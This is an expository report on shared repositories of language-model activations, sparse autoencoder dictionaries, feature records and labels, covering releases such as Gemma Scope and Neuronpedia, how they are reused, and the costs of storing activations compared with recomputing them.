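# Shared repositories of activations and features for interpretability research

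## What would a shared repository of activations and features contain?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Most of it concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers record the numbers that a network computes along the way, break them into simpler parts, and write short descriptions of what the parts seem to respond to. A group can do this privately for a single paper or publish the results for others to reuse. A shared repository would keep this material available in agreed formats, with a record of where each item came from.

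### One sentence inside a model

A language model reads text as tokens, entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. Common words get one token, and rarer words are split into fragments, so "tokenized" becomes "token" plus "ized". *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the reference guide to TransformerLens, an open-source library for looking inside models, runs the sentence "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" through GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The nine words make ten tokens because the library adds a start marker at the front.

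The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small) and adds a second vector for the token's position. This sum is the starting value of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of that starting value and the output of every layer so far. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both parts read from the stream and add their results to it.

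The token "fox" enters the first layer as 768 numbers. Twelve attention heads, working in parallel, weight the tokens up to and including "fox" and copy information from them. The layer adds their combined output, also 768 numbers, to the stream. The MLP then maps the stream's contents to 3,072 neurons, maps the result back to 768 numbers and adds those to the stream. Eleven more layers repeat these steps, and the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

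An activation is any one of these lists of numbers, computed at one place for one token. The name for the place is a hook point. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a hook point passes its input through unchanged until a researcher attaches a function to it, and that function can copy the numbers out or alter them before the model carries on. These are the main hook points in the first layer, which the library numbers 0:

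| Hook point | What it holds | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | residual stream entering the layer | 768 |
| `blocks.0.attn.hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_v` | working vectors of the attention heads | 12 × 64 each |
| `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` | weight each head gives to each of the ten tokens | 12 × 10 |
| `blocks.0.hook_attn_out` | what attention adds to the stream | 768 |
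| `blocks.0.hook_resid_mid` | residual stream between attention and MLP | 768 |
| `blocks.0.mlp.hook_post` | the MLP's neurons | 3,072 |
| `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out` | what the MLP adds to the stream | 768 |
| `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` | residual stream leaving the layer | 768 |

Recording every named activation in all twelve layers for a 44-character sentence would produce about 1.8 million numbers, or 7 megabytes at four bytes each. Keeping only the residual stream at the end of each layer would cut this to 92,160 numbers, or about 370 kilobytes.

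### Breaking an activation into parts

A single number out of the 768 rarely means much. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that read and write it, without changing the model's behavior, so no individual coordinate is special. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) also cite the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model often has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron responds to several. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations, hoping that each concept has its own direction and that only a few are active at any one token.

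The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it by an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers into a much longer list $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}(f) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

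Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. In the JumpReLU version used for Gemma Scope, an entry keeps its value if it exceeds a learned threshold and becomes zero otherwise. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}(f(x)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

whose first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term counts the non-zero entries of $f(x)$ and charges a price $\lambda$ for each. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, and each column is one latent.

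Suppose the activation has three numbers, $x = (1.3,\ 1.5,\ 1.0)$, and the dictionary has five latents. To keep the arithmetic short, let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder and let both $b$ vectors be zero. (Gemma Scope's encoders start training with the decoder's directions, and then the two drift apart.) The encoder multiplies each direction by $x$, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

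| Latent | Direction | Direction · $x$ | Threshold | Entry in $f(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.30 | 1.70 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.98 | 0.50 | 1.98 |
| 5 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0 |

Only latents 3 and 4 exceed their thresholds. The decoder adds 1.00 × (0, 0, 1) to 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and gets (1.188, 1.584, 1.0), which differs from $x$ by a squared error of 0.0196. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the loss is 0.0196 + 0.10 = 0.1196. Activating latent 5 at 0.14 would make the reconstruction exact, but having a third active latent would raise the loss to 0.15. The encoding therefore omits the small component along latent 5, and someone who has only $f(x)$ cannot recover it.

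Real dictionaries are far larger. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing them, hosts one for layer 5 (counting from 0) of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. This dictionary has 16,384 latents for representing activations of 2,304 numbers each. Neuronpedia lists about 68 of the latents as active on average.

Lieberum and colleagues reserve "latent" for a learned direction and "feature" for a concept that the model is supposed to represent; earlier papers used "feature" for both. The distinction matters because, of the two, a repository can store only latents. Latent 4 in the example is a direction that helps reconstruct activations from a small number of latents. Experiments on the model are needed to determine whether it uses that direction as a concept.

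This report often refers to three relatives of the SAE. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. This makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another across layers, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2*. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to an activation while the model runs, to push the output towards some topic or manner. A natural language autoencoder uses one language model to describe an activation in English and a second to rebuild the activation from that description, without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced this method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

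### Four kinds of object

A shared repository could hold raw activations, dictionaries, feature records or labels. Researchers make each of these from the one before it. The sizes below are estimates for one layer of Gemma 2 2B and a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

| Object | Basis of the estimate | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 4 billion tokens × 2,304 numbers × 4 bytes | 37 terabytes |
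| Dictionary | two matrices of 2,304 × 16,384 numbers, 4 bytes each | 300 megabytes |
| Feature records | 16,384 latents × 67 kilobytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| Labels | 16,384 labels × 90 bytes | 1.5 megabytes |

Lieberum and colleagues used this token count to train dictionaries of this width. The model's width comes from *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, a published set of tools for the same model. The figure of 67 kilobytes per latent is an average over everything Neuronpedia held in March 2025, when Lin (2025) counted more than 4 terabytes for more than 60 million latents in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*.

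Researchers can use raw activations to train something new, such as another dictionary or a probe, which is a small classifier that tests whether an activation carries a given piece of information. Storing them takes a lot of space, and Gemma Scope saved about 20 pebibytes. The residual stream is a sum of contributions from different layers, so researchers can't tell from a stored copy what each layer contributed. They also need the model itself to change an activation and see how the output changes.

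A dictionary is small enough to download, and users apply it to their own activations to see which latents respond to a prompt or to steer the model with them. They lose whatever the reconstruction leaves out. One can measure this by replacing the model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and checking how well the model still predicts text. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* reports that a dictionary at layer 12 raises the prediction loss, where lower is better, from 2.94 to 3.05. The increase is small compared with the loss of 12.44 when the layer's activations are removed. But an average can hide a concept that the dictionary misses entirely, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that SAEs have unpredictable gaps of this sort.

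A feature record is the page for one latent, and it lets people search a dictionary or check a label without running a model. For example, the Neuronpedia record for latent 4671 in the layer-5 dictionary names the dictionary, the hook point and the text collection, and lists the output tokens whose scores the latent raises most. "Dataset" and its variants, in English and Chinese, are at the top of the list, which also includes "plaintiffs". The latent fires on 0.484% of tokens, which would come to about 23,000 occurrences in the 4.7 million tokens of text behind the record. By Lin's totals, Neuronpedia stored about fifty activations per latent on average, so the record for a latent like this one omits nearly all of its occurrences. Records keep the strongest examples and omit the weak ones first, even though low activations may hide further meanings, as Anthropic's researchers concede in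 a passage quoted in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026).

A label is a phrase that summarizes the record. A language model usually writes it by looking for what the strongest examples have in common. For latent 4671, GPT-4o mini wrote "references to training datasets and their characteristics in machine learning contexts". People search by label, and labels make a diagram of a model's internal steps readable. They are the easiest of the four to replace. For example, Neuronpedia's *fall update* announced new labels for many Gemma Scope latents, written with a newer method.

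A latent's label can leave out its effect on the model's output, even when the record includes that effect. Neuronpedia shows two labels for a transcoder latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one reading "download" and the other describing the word "download" and its variants. Both describe the text that activates the latent. But the tokens whose scores this latent lowers most are also "download" and its variants, so it seems to make the model less likely to repeat the word, and neither label mentions that. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* makes the general point that such interpretations are based entirely on the text that activates a latent and are, in principle, independent of its influence on the model's behaviour.

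### The question, and the arguments in outline

Should the field build standard, openly shared stores of these objects, and if so, of which ones?

The most practical argument for sharing is that it would save money and computing time. Lieberum and colleagues say that the cost of training a full suite of SAEs limits research outside industry. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, estimates in *interpretability infra at frontier scale* that collecting activations on 3 billion tokens at naive speed would take about a year of continuous computing. Using the same activations and features would also let groups compare their results more directly. Lin (2026) makes this argument in *Introducing: interp-engine* for a standard set of 34 hook points across models. A shared platform might also help scattered researchers build on each other's findings, as Neuronpedia argued by analogy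 with the internet platforms that served research on the human genome.

One objection is that anyone who has an open model can recompute its activations, so storing them may be a waste. Dictionaries may also be too unstable to serve as a reference, since Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Researchers may also move on from these methods before a store has been useful enough to justify building it. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presented a large new suite of SAEs while acknowledging that the team had given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. Finally, activations computed on private text could expose the people who wrote it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B was usually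 better at inferring attributes such as a blogger's age group or an essayist's native language from English descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself.

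## What has been shared so far, and who uses it?

Researchers published browsable collections of neurons before they had dictionaries to share. OpenAI's Microscope website covered several networks that process images. For every unit, it showed a synthetic image that a program had adjusted step by step to activate the unit strongly. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* credits this method to Chris Olah, who combined several earlier techniques in 2017. Neuroscope, a website by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, covered language models and gave each neuron a page of the passages of real text that activated it most. Neither site explained the neurons, so visitors had to work out what the examples had in common.

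In May 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 read text excerpts that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and write a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 also named clusters of similar explanations, as Willison noted in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. OpenAI published the explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2, with a score for each. To compute the score, GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of a text. The score was higher when the predictions were closer to the real values.

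Neuronpedia began that summer as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin, its founder, built it from OpenAI's data and code and from Neuroscope's examples, and then turned it into a role-playing game. Players read text that activated a neuron and wrote an explanation of the neuron, which a language model scored. They wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin hoped to use such explanations to fine-tune models to explain neurons accurately.

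Players could compete with GPT-4 on the quality of their explanations, but not on the number. GPT-2 small, a very small model, has 36,864 neurons, so 10,000 explanations would cover at most 27% of them. A single Gemma Scope dictionary has 16,384 latents for one layer. Lin, however, says the game closed in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question. Neuronpedia then began hosting other people's dictionaries. In March 2024 it opened an interface that let researchers' programs fetch records and steer models.

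### The large releases

Most of what laboratories have published since then is dictionaries. These are the main releases, along with one large set of neuron descriptions:

| Release | Models | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | SAEs for every layer of the 2B and 9B models and some layers of the 27B model |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 SAEs covering every layer |
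| Transluce's descriptions, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | a written description of every MLP neuron |
| Goodfire's SAEs, 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B | one SAE per model |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | SAEs and transcoders |
| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | Qwen 3.5 | SAEs, three of them on Neuronpedia |

The releases differ most in how much of a model they cover. Gemma Scope has separate dictionaries for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Gemma 2 2B, so a researcher can follow a computation through the whole model. Llama Scope, by the OpenMOSS group at Fudan University, offers similar coverage for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. A dictionary for only one layer doesn't show which earlier latents produced a given latent, or what later layers do with it.

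Goodfire released an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B in January 2025. Neuronpedia added the model ten months later "by popular demand" and described it as the largest model the site had supported, according to its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Visitors can browse the SAE's latents and run the model.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, worked with neurons instead. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, for a total of 458,752. That is too many to describe by hand, and long exchanges with a frontier model would be expensive, so Transluce developed a cheaper automated method. Its release adds descriptions but no dictionary, because anyone who downloads Llama already has the neurons.

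Smaller contributions extend coverage to more models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, June 2026) lists 14 SAEs that Neuronpedia had recently added, each for a different model. Three came from Alibaba's Qwen-Scope. They have 32,000, 64,000 and 80,000 latents and were trained on Qwen 3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Individual researchers trained most of the others. Each of the 14 covers a single layer near the middle of its model and comes with automatically written labels.

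Some contributions come from individuals. Julius Han contributed an SAE with 65,536 latents for layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its records on Neuronpedia have much the same layout as those for an SAE from Google, so the two are easy to browse side by side, though they may not be equally good.

### Neurons, attention heads and lenses

In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons, partly because they had come to believe that neurons were easier to interpret than the field had assumed. Goodfire published an atlas of neurons in November, together with a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open Alibaba model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage when the alternative was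 random text. Random text is an easy contrast, and this test can't show how a neuron differs from others with similar descriptions, which someone who finds it through a search needs to know.

The same month, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a much larger collection, with 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. At most about 15% of the neurons have an explanation, but there are still 130 times as many explanations as the players of the old game wrote.

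The same post added *ICA Lens*, by Sida Liu, Feijiang Han and colleagues. It uses independent component analysis, a statistical method that looks for directions along which the data are far from a bell curve. One example is a direction that fires strongly on one recurring word or topic and hardly at all elsewhere. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest trying the tool before training a costly SAE. If it works well, the expense of training dictionaries becomes a weaker argument for sharing them.

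A collection can also consist of experimental results. The *Neuron Persona Library* covers all 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B. For each neuron, it records the model's reply to "Who are you?" once with the neuron pushed up and once with it pushed down, for a total of 884,736 replies. In 34,220 of them, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing up neuron 271 in layer 7, for example, made it answer that it was a smallpox virus. Visitors can search the replies and download them as a spreadsheet.

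The experiment behind this library produced almost 1.9 million replies, counting retries at lower strength, which took far more computing than a reader would want to repeat for a single question. Its makers disclose that they used only one prompt and that no human has checked the labels, which Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote. They also report that, under strong pushes, about a third of the replies change when the same experiment runs in batches of a different layout. The clear personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared in a rerun with three layouts.

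Tools that need less preparation have spread to more models. Anthropic's HeadVis gives each attention head a page showing its typical patterns. One page for Qwen 3.5 0.8B shows a head that attends to earlier copies of a repeated species name to retrieve the token that followed. Lin and Chanin report more than 36,000 such pages across 37 models, all made from the same text collection, and offer the underlying measurements for download. In July Neuronpedia provided ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 models, up to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. These lenses are tools for reading directions in the residual stream, and Neuronpedia is asking outsiders to contribute more for larger models and other model families.

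### What Neuronpedia stores

Lin opened Neuronpedia's code and data to the public in March 2025. At that time, the site had more than 4 terabytes of data covering 11 models, including over 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. Anyone can download the data and load it into a private copy of the site. Researchers can also load their own dictionaries there and keep them private or share them.

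By late 2026 Neuronpedia listed 43 models and gave its size as more than 5 terabytes. Both sizes are rounded down, so the growth is approximate, but the data seem to have grown far less than the number of models. The single-layer SAEs of 2026 probably explain much of the difference. Gemma Scope alone contributed hundreds of dictionaries for three sizes of model, whereas many of the newer models have just one dictionary. The list of models omits the Llama 3 8B Instruct model that Julius Han's SAE was trained on.

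Each of the 3 billion activations is a text excerpt with the values that one latent takes on its tokens, not a full activation. They total 4 terabytes, so they average at most about 1.3 kilobytes each, including the text. The residual stream at one hook point takes 3 kilobytes per token in GPT-2 small, one of the smallest models on the site, and 9 kilobytes in Gemma 2 2B.

None of the large releases appears to include full activations in bulk. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) describe the downloadable files for new SAEs as top activations, explanations and other metadata. The files for attention heads contain summary measurements and example sequences. Lieberum and colleagues published the Gemma Scope dictionaries, but the activations behind them would take up more than four thousand times the space of everything on Neuronpedia.

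Anyone who needs more than the stored examples has to run the model again. For small jobs, visitors to Neuronpedia can use the more than 20 models it runs, but the limits can be tight. For natural language autoencoders, each user can make 120 requests an hour by default, with up to 16 tokens per request. That allows at most 1,920 tokens an hour, or two or three pages of text, though researchers can ask for more.

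### Who uses the releases

The best count of reuse comes from a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They gathered 199 records up to 12 October 2026, removed duplicates and work outside their scope, and classified the remaining 138 studies. At least 64 of these (46%) use or compare an existing dictionary and don't have building one as their main contribution.

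The true number is probably higher. The survey gives no total for the category, only counts by what the researchers did with the dictionaries, and a study can count under several activities:

| What studies did with an existing dictionary | Studies |
|---|---|
| Described the latents or the model's representations | 64 |
| Edited the model's behavior or built a system | 55 |
| Predicted or diagnosed an outcome | 18 |
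| Traced how one part of the computation depends on another | 7 |

Any study that only edited or only predicted would add to the 64. For comparison, 22 studies in the first row's activity changed the geometry or structure of dictionaries, and no other kind of new design had more. A team may reuse its own dictionary, so an existing dictionary isn't always public. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that their counts don't measure how common a practice is across the field. Even so, a large part of the research on SAEs now starts from existing dictionaries.

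Gemma Scope made possible a well-known test of whether SAEs are useful. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the SAE latents of Gemma 2 9B and compared them with probes on the original activations. The SAE probes seemed to do better when they combined latents across many tokens, but their advantage shrank once the ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that this doesn't settle whether SAEs are useful, because other groups got positive results with different tasks and classifiers. Sharing the SAEs let several groups argue about the same ones, which would have been much harder if each group had trained its own.

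Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the residual stream, MLPs and attention layers to find the latents that help Gemma 2 2B decide whether a text is positive or negative. They then amplified those latents and measured how well the model classified sentences. Its score rose from 45.3 to 82.5 out of 100 with one prompt, but only from 86.4 to 89.4 with another, so the gain depends heavily on the prompt. The experiment needed all three kinds of dictionary, which a single-layer release could not have supplied.

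Shone and Dunlap (2026) used Transluce's neuron descriptions two years after Transluce released them. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studies what neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct add to the model's output. One neuron in layer 28 promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap could check and improve on Transluce's public description of when the neuron activates, which doesn't mention John.

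Other signs of use are weaker. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, counted 794 stars and 98 forks for Neuronpedia's code in April 2026. Starring a project takes one click, and forking it makes a copy that someone can develop further. Neither number includes people who only download the data or browse the site. Contributions are slightly better evidence. For example, the MIT Media Lab worked with Neuronpedia on an experimental interface, and an outside contributor, Francesco Zaffino, adapted a natural language autoencoder for one model to explain the SAE latents of a different one.

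### Concentration on a few models

One worry is that shared resources draw research towards the models that have them. The literature does lean towards small models. The paper that introduced NNsight, a library for reading and changing a model's activations, surveyed 184 papers and found that 60.6% used smaller, weaker models.

Neuronpedia also concentrates on two families of open models, so researchers who use it learn mostly about those. Of its 43 listed models, 21 belong to Google's Gemma family and 12 to Alibaba's Qwen family. At least 25 of the 43 have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The list has no Claude or Gemini models, and the only OpenAI models are GPT-2 small, the open model gpt-oss-20b and a small experimental network.

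The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues is consistent with this. It documents six findings in detail, and the five that concern real language models all rest on Gemma 2 2B or 9B, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, or GPT-2 small. The findings are illustrations, not a random sample, but the models used closely match those that had plenty of public dictionaries by 2024.

Sharing did not necessarily cause the concentration. A model with 2 billion parameters runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card, so academics would favor small models anyway, and laboratories may have made dictionaries for models that people were already using. Neuronpedia's choices do reinforce popularity to some extent. In June 2026 Lin and Chanin asked users which models they cared about most so that they could prioritize those. This is a sensible way to spend limited effort, but it makes a model with few users less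 likely to get the material that would attract more.

The clearest evidence that releases shape research comes from a study of one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of making it answer in a chosen language. Directions taken directly from the residual stream scored 84.5 out of 100, and directions built from SAE latents scored 42.3. The first method could use any layer and did best at layer 20. The second could use only layers 4, 12, 18, 20 and 25, because no one had published SAEs for the others. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the gap can't be attributed to the SAEs themselves, since the choice of layers may account for part of it.

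Shared resources also cover more models than before. Neuronpedia went from 11 models to 43 in under two years, with additions including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 32B. Most of this added coverage is limited to one dictionary, a lens or a set of attention heads per model. Researchers who want to follow a computation from the first layer to the last still have far fewer models to choose from, largely those that Google and a few other groups decided to cover in full.

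## Why store activations when the model can be run again?

Anyone with a copy of an open model can recompute its activations, so a public store of them would be useful only if it cost less than running the model again or provided something a rerun can't.

### How large the files get

The size of a collection of activations is the product of four numbers:

$$\text{size} = T \times d \times b \times H$$

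Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is how many numbers each activation has, $b$ is the bytes per number and $H$ is the number of hook points. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their dictionaries on 8 billion tokens. At one hook point in Gemma 2 9B, each token produces 3,584 numbers of four bytes, so the files take up

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \times 1 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

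or 115 terabytes. The researchers count in tebibytes, which are about 10% larger, and round the result to 100.

Lieberum and colleagues recorded activations at three places in every layer. That makes 126 hook points across the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, and 78 across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, each with 2,304 numbers in the 2B model. The formula then gives roughly 18 pebibytes (a pebibyte is 1,126 terabytes), close to the 17 they report. The total came to about 20 pebibytes because they used 16 billion tokens for the largest dictionaries, added some layers of the 27B model and kept spare tokens. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes, almost five times as much.

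The eight billion tokens of text take 32 gigabytes at four bytes each, less than a three-thousandth of the space needed for the activations at one hook point. A repository could publish the text with exact instructions for computing the activations and let users run the model themselves. That wouldn't work for Gemma Scope, whose text came from the same distribution as the training data of the first Gemma models. Google hasn't published that data, so outsiders can compute the same kind of activations but can't reproduce the originals.

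### What it costs to keep them and move them

Storage prices differ by a factor of twenty. Standard Intelligence's *How to Rack 30 Petabytes of Storage* compares several options for a company that trains models on video. Amazon's S3 service charges $21 per terabyte per month for very large collections, and Cloudflare's list price for a similar service is $15. The company's own disks, in a rented space in San Francisco, cost about $1. At those rates the monthly bills for activations would be:

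| Storage | Per terabyte | One layer and site, 115 TB | Gemma Scope, 20 PiB | Gemma Scope 2, 110 PB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | $21 | $2,400 | $473,000 | $2.3 million |
| Cloudflare R2 | $15 | $1,700 | $338,000 | $1.65 million |
| Own disks | $1 | $115 | $22,500 | $110,000 |

Amazon's storage price has hardly changed in the past few years. In 2024, storing a terabyte cost about $0.79 a day, or $24 a month, at the rate for smaller amounts.

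The $1 figure covers electricity, internet access and equipment depreciation, but not staff time. Standard Intelligence bought mostly used drives, keeps no backup and accepts that some drives will fail, because losing any 5% of its training data would make little difference. Losing 5% of the activations used to train a dictionary would also make little difference, but missing files would matter much more to someone checking a published result.

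Hugging Face, the website where most open models are published, is the obvious place to host a public collection. According to its *Storage limits*, free accounts get public space on a "best-effort" basis, and paying users can add more for $10 to $12 per terabyte per month. The largest add-on listed is 50 terabytes, which would hold less than half of the activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Anything bigger needs an Enterprise plan or a special arrangement.

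Downloading activations can cost more than storing them. Amazon usually charges $0.09 per gigabyte to send data out to the internet, with lower rates as the volume grows, according to the storage vendor Cloudian. Downloading the 115 terabytes once would cost about $8,800, more than storing them for three months. At the $0.05 per gigabyte that Standard Intelligence assumes for very large volumes, downloading all the activations used to train Gemma Scope once would cost $1.1 million.

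According to AWS's *Amazon S3 FAQs*, moving data between storage and rented computers in the same region is free, so researchers who do their computing there pay no transfer fee. The owner of a store can also make whoever requests the files pay for the download. This protects the owner from an unpredictable bill, but small groups would then face a cost that sharing was supposed to spare them. Cloudflare charges nothing for downloads.

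### Is storing cheaper than running the model again?

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them once more. They expected this to hold in general, though the exact ratio depends on the model and the equipment.

Lieberum and colleagues reused the same activations because they trained several SAEs for each combination of model, location and dictionary size, each with a different balance between accuracy and sparsity. Their release contains more than 2,000 SAEs for just over 400 combinations. Storing the activations also let them retrain a dictionary whenever they wanted to try a new setting. If they had known every setting in advance, they could have run the model once, fed each activation to all the SAEs in training and then discarded it. They name this as one case where storage loses its advantage,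 along with cases where disk space is short or disks are slow.

Slow access is the condition most likely to cause problems for outsiders. An SAE is small enough to process activations very quickly, so training one on Gemma 2 9B without delays requires reading more than a gibibyte of data per second. At that speed, 115 terabytes would arrive in about 30 hours, but an ordinary one-gigabit connection would take almost 11 days. DeepMind worked around the problem within its own data centers by having several training jobs share servers that read each batch from disk once, but a university group can't do that with files on the other side of the country.

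Goodfire has published enough detail about one large run to work out a break-even point between storing activations and rerunning the model. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording the activations of one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 3 billion tokens. The run took six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, or 480 GPU-hours, and produced 33 terabytes of compressed activations.

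Let $R$ be the cost of such a run, $V$ the size in terabytes, $s$ the monthly storage price per terabyte, $m$ the number of months, and $e$ the fee for moving a terabyte to the user. If people use the activations $n$ more times after the first run, repeating it every time costs $nR$. Keeping a copy costs $sVm + neV$. The two are equal when

$$n = \frac{sVm}{R - eV}$$

If moving the data costs as much as a new run or more, no number of reuses is enough. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $3, so that $R$ is $1,440. Over one year, the results are:

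| Where the copy is | Storage for a year | Fee per use | Reuses needed to save money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, with computing in the same region | $8,300 | none | 6 |
| Amazon, with downloads over the internet | $8,300 | $2,850 | never |
| Cloudflare | $5,900 | none | 5 |
| Own disks | $400 | none | 1 |

These numbers leave out engineering time. Including it would probably favor storage, since downloading a file is easier than running a trillion-parameter model. The numbers also depend on the price of a GPU-hour, but even at $6 instead of $3, Amazon's download fee would be almost as much as the cost of a new run.

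Based on the same figures, DeepMind's rule might hold for DeepMind and fail for others. Keeping Goodfire's 33 terabytes for 100 days on disks at $1 per terabyte per month would cost $110, 13 times less than the run. At Amazon's price it would cost $2,310, more than the run. The comparison is rough, because Lieberum and colleagues don't give the prices behind their ratio and Kimi is a much larger model than Gemma. But storing activations is more likely to save money for a company with its own disks and many experiments planned on the same layer than for a student who needs the data once.

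One run computes every layer, so recording all of them takes little more computation than recording only the last, but the storage bill grows with each hook point. Storage is also more worthwhile for large models than for small ones, because computation grows faster with model size than activation length does. Gemma 2 9B has over 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but its activations are less than five times as long. A public store for GPT-2 small would cost very little, but it would also save users very little computation.

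### Better storage against faster models

Tilde Research built *Activault*, an open-source tool, to make storing activations practical for people outside the large laboratories. The tool records a model's activations, uploads them to cloud storage and streams them back during training. It fetches the next file while a program works on the current one, so training is rarely delayed. Tilde Research says this cuts the usual cost of managing activations by a factor of four to eight. Tilde Research also calls recomputing activations for every training run "enormously inefficient" and points out that they are not kept afterwards, so they cannot be shared.

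The project that inspired Activault shows how a store could help someone with modest equipment. It put about 2 terabytes of activations in a public Amazon store, covering 678 million tokens from one layer of GPT-2 small. Using the activations for 300 million of those tokens, a machine with a 16-gigabyte graphics card trained an SAE with 24,576 latents in 26 minutes, without loading the language model. The machine was in the same Amazon region as the files, though, and Tilde Research warns its own users to do the same because large jobs can otherwise be slow and expensive.

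Running models has become much faster. Most research code uses Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is convenient but slow. Companies that run public chatbots use inference servers, programs that keep GPUs busy by merging many requests and splitting long ones. This makes activations hard to record, because the tokens of one document are mixed with those of others.

Goodfire adapted SGLang, an inference server, to store activations. The program first copies each activation to a reserved area of the GPU's own memory, which is quick and lets the model keep running. A second process then moves the copy to the computer's main memory. A third process separates the batch into documents, records which token each activation belongs to, compresses the data and writes it to disk. Goodfire also had the model read existing text instead of generating new text, because a model can process many tokens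 of existing text at once but generates new tokens one at a time.

Each machine recorded 14,000 tokens per second. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have kept the same machines busy for close to a week, which at $3 per GPU-hour would have cost about $40,000 instead of $1,440. At that price, a stored copy would have paid for itself the first time anyone reused it, even with a year of storage and Amazon's download fee. Goodfire's software improvements removed most of the financial reason to share these activations.

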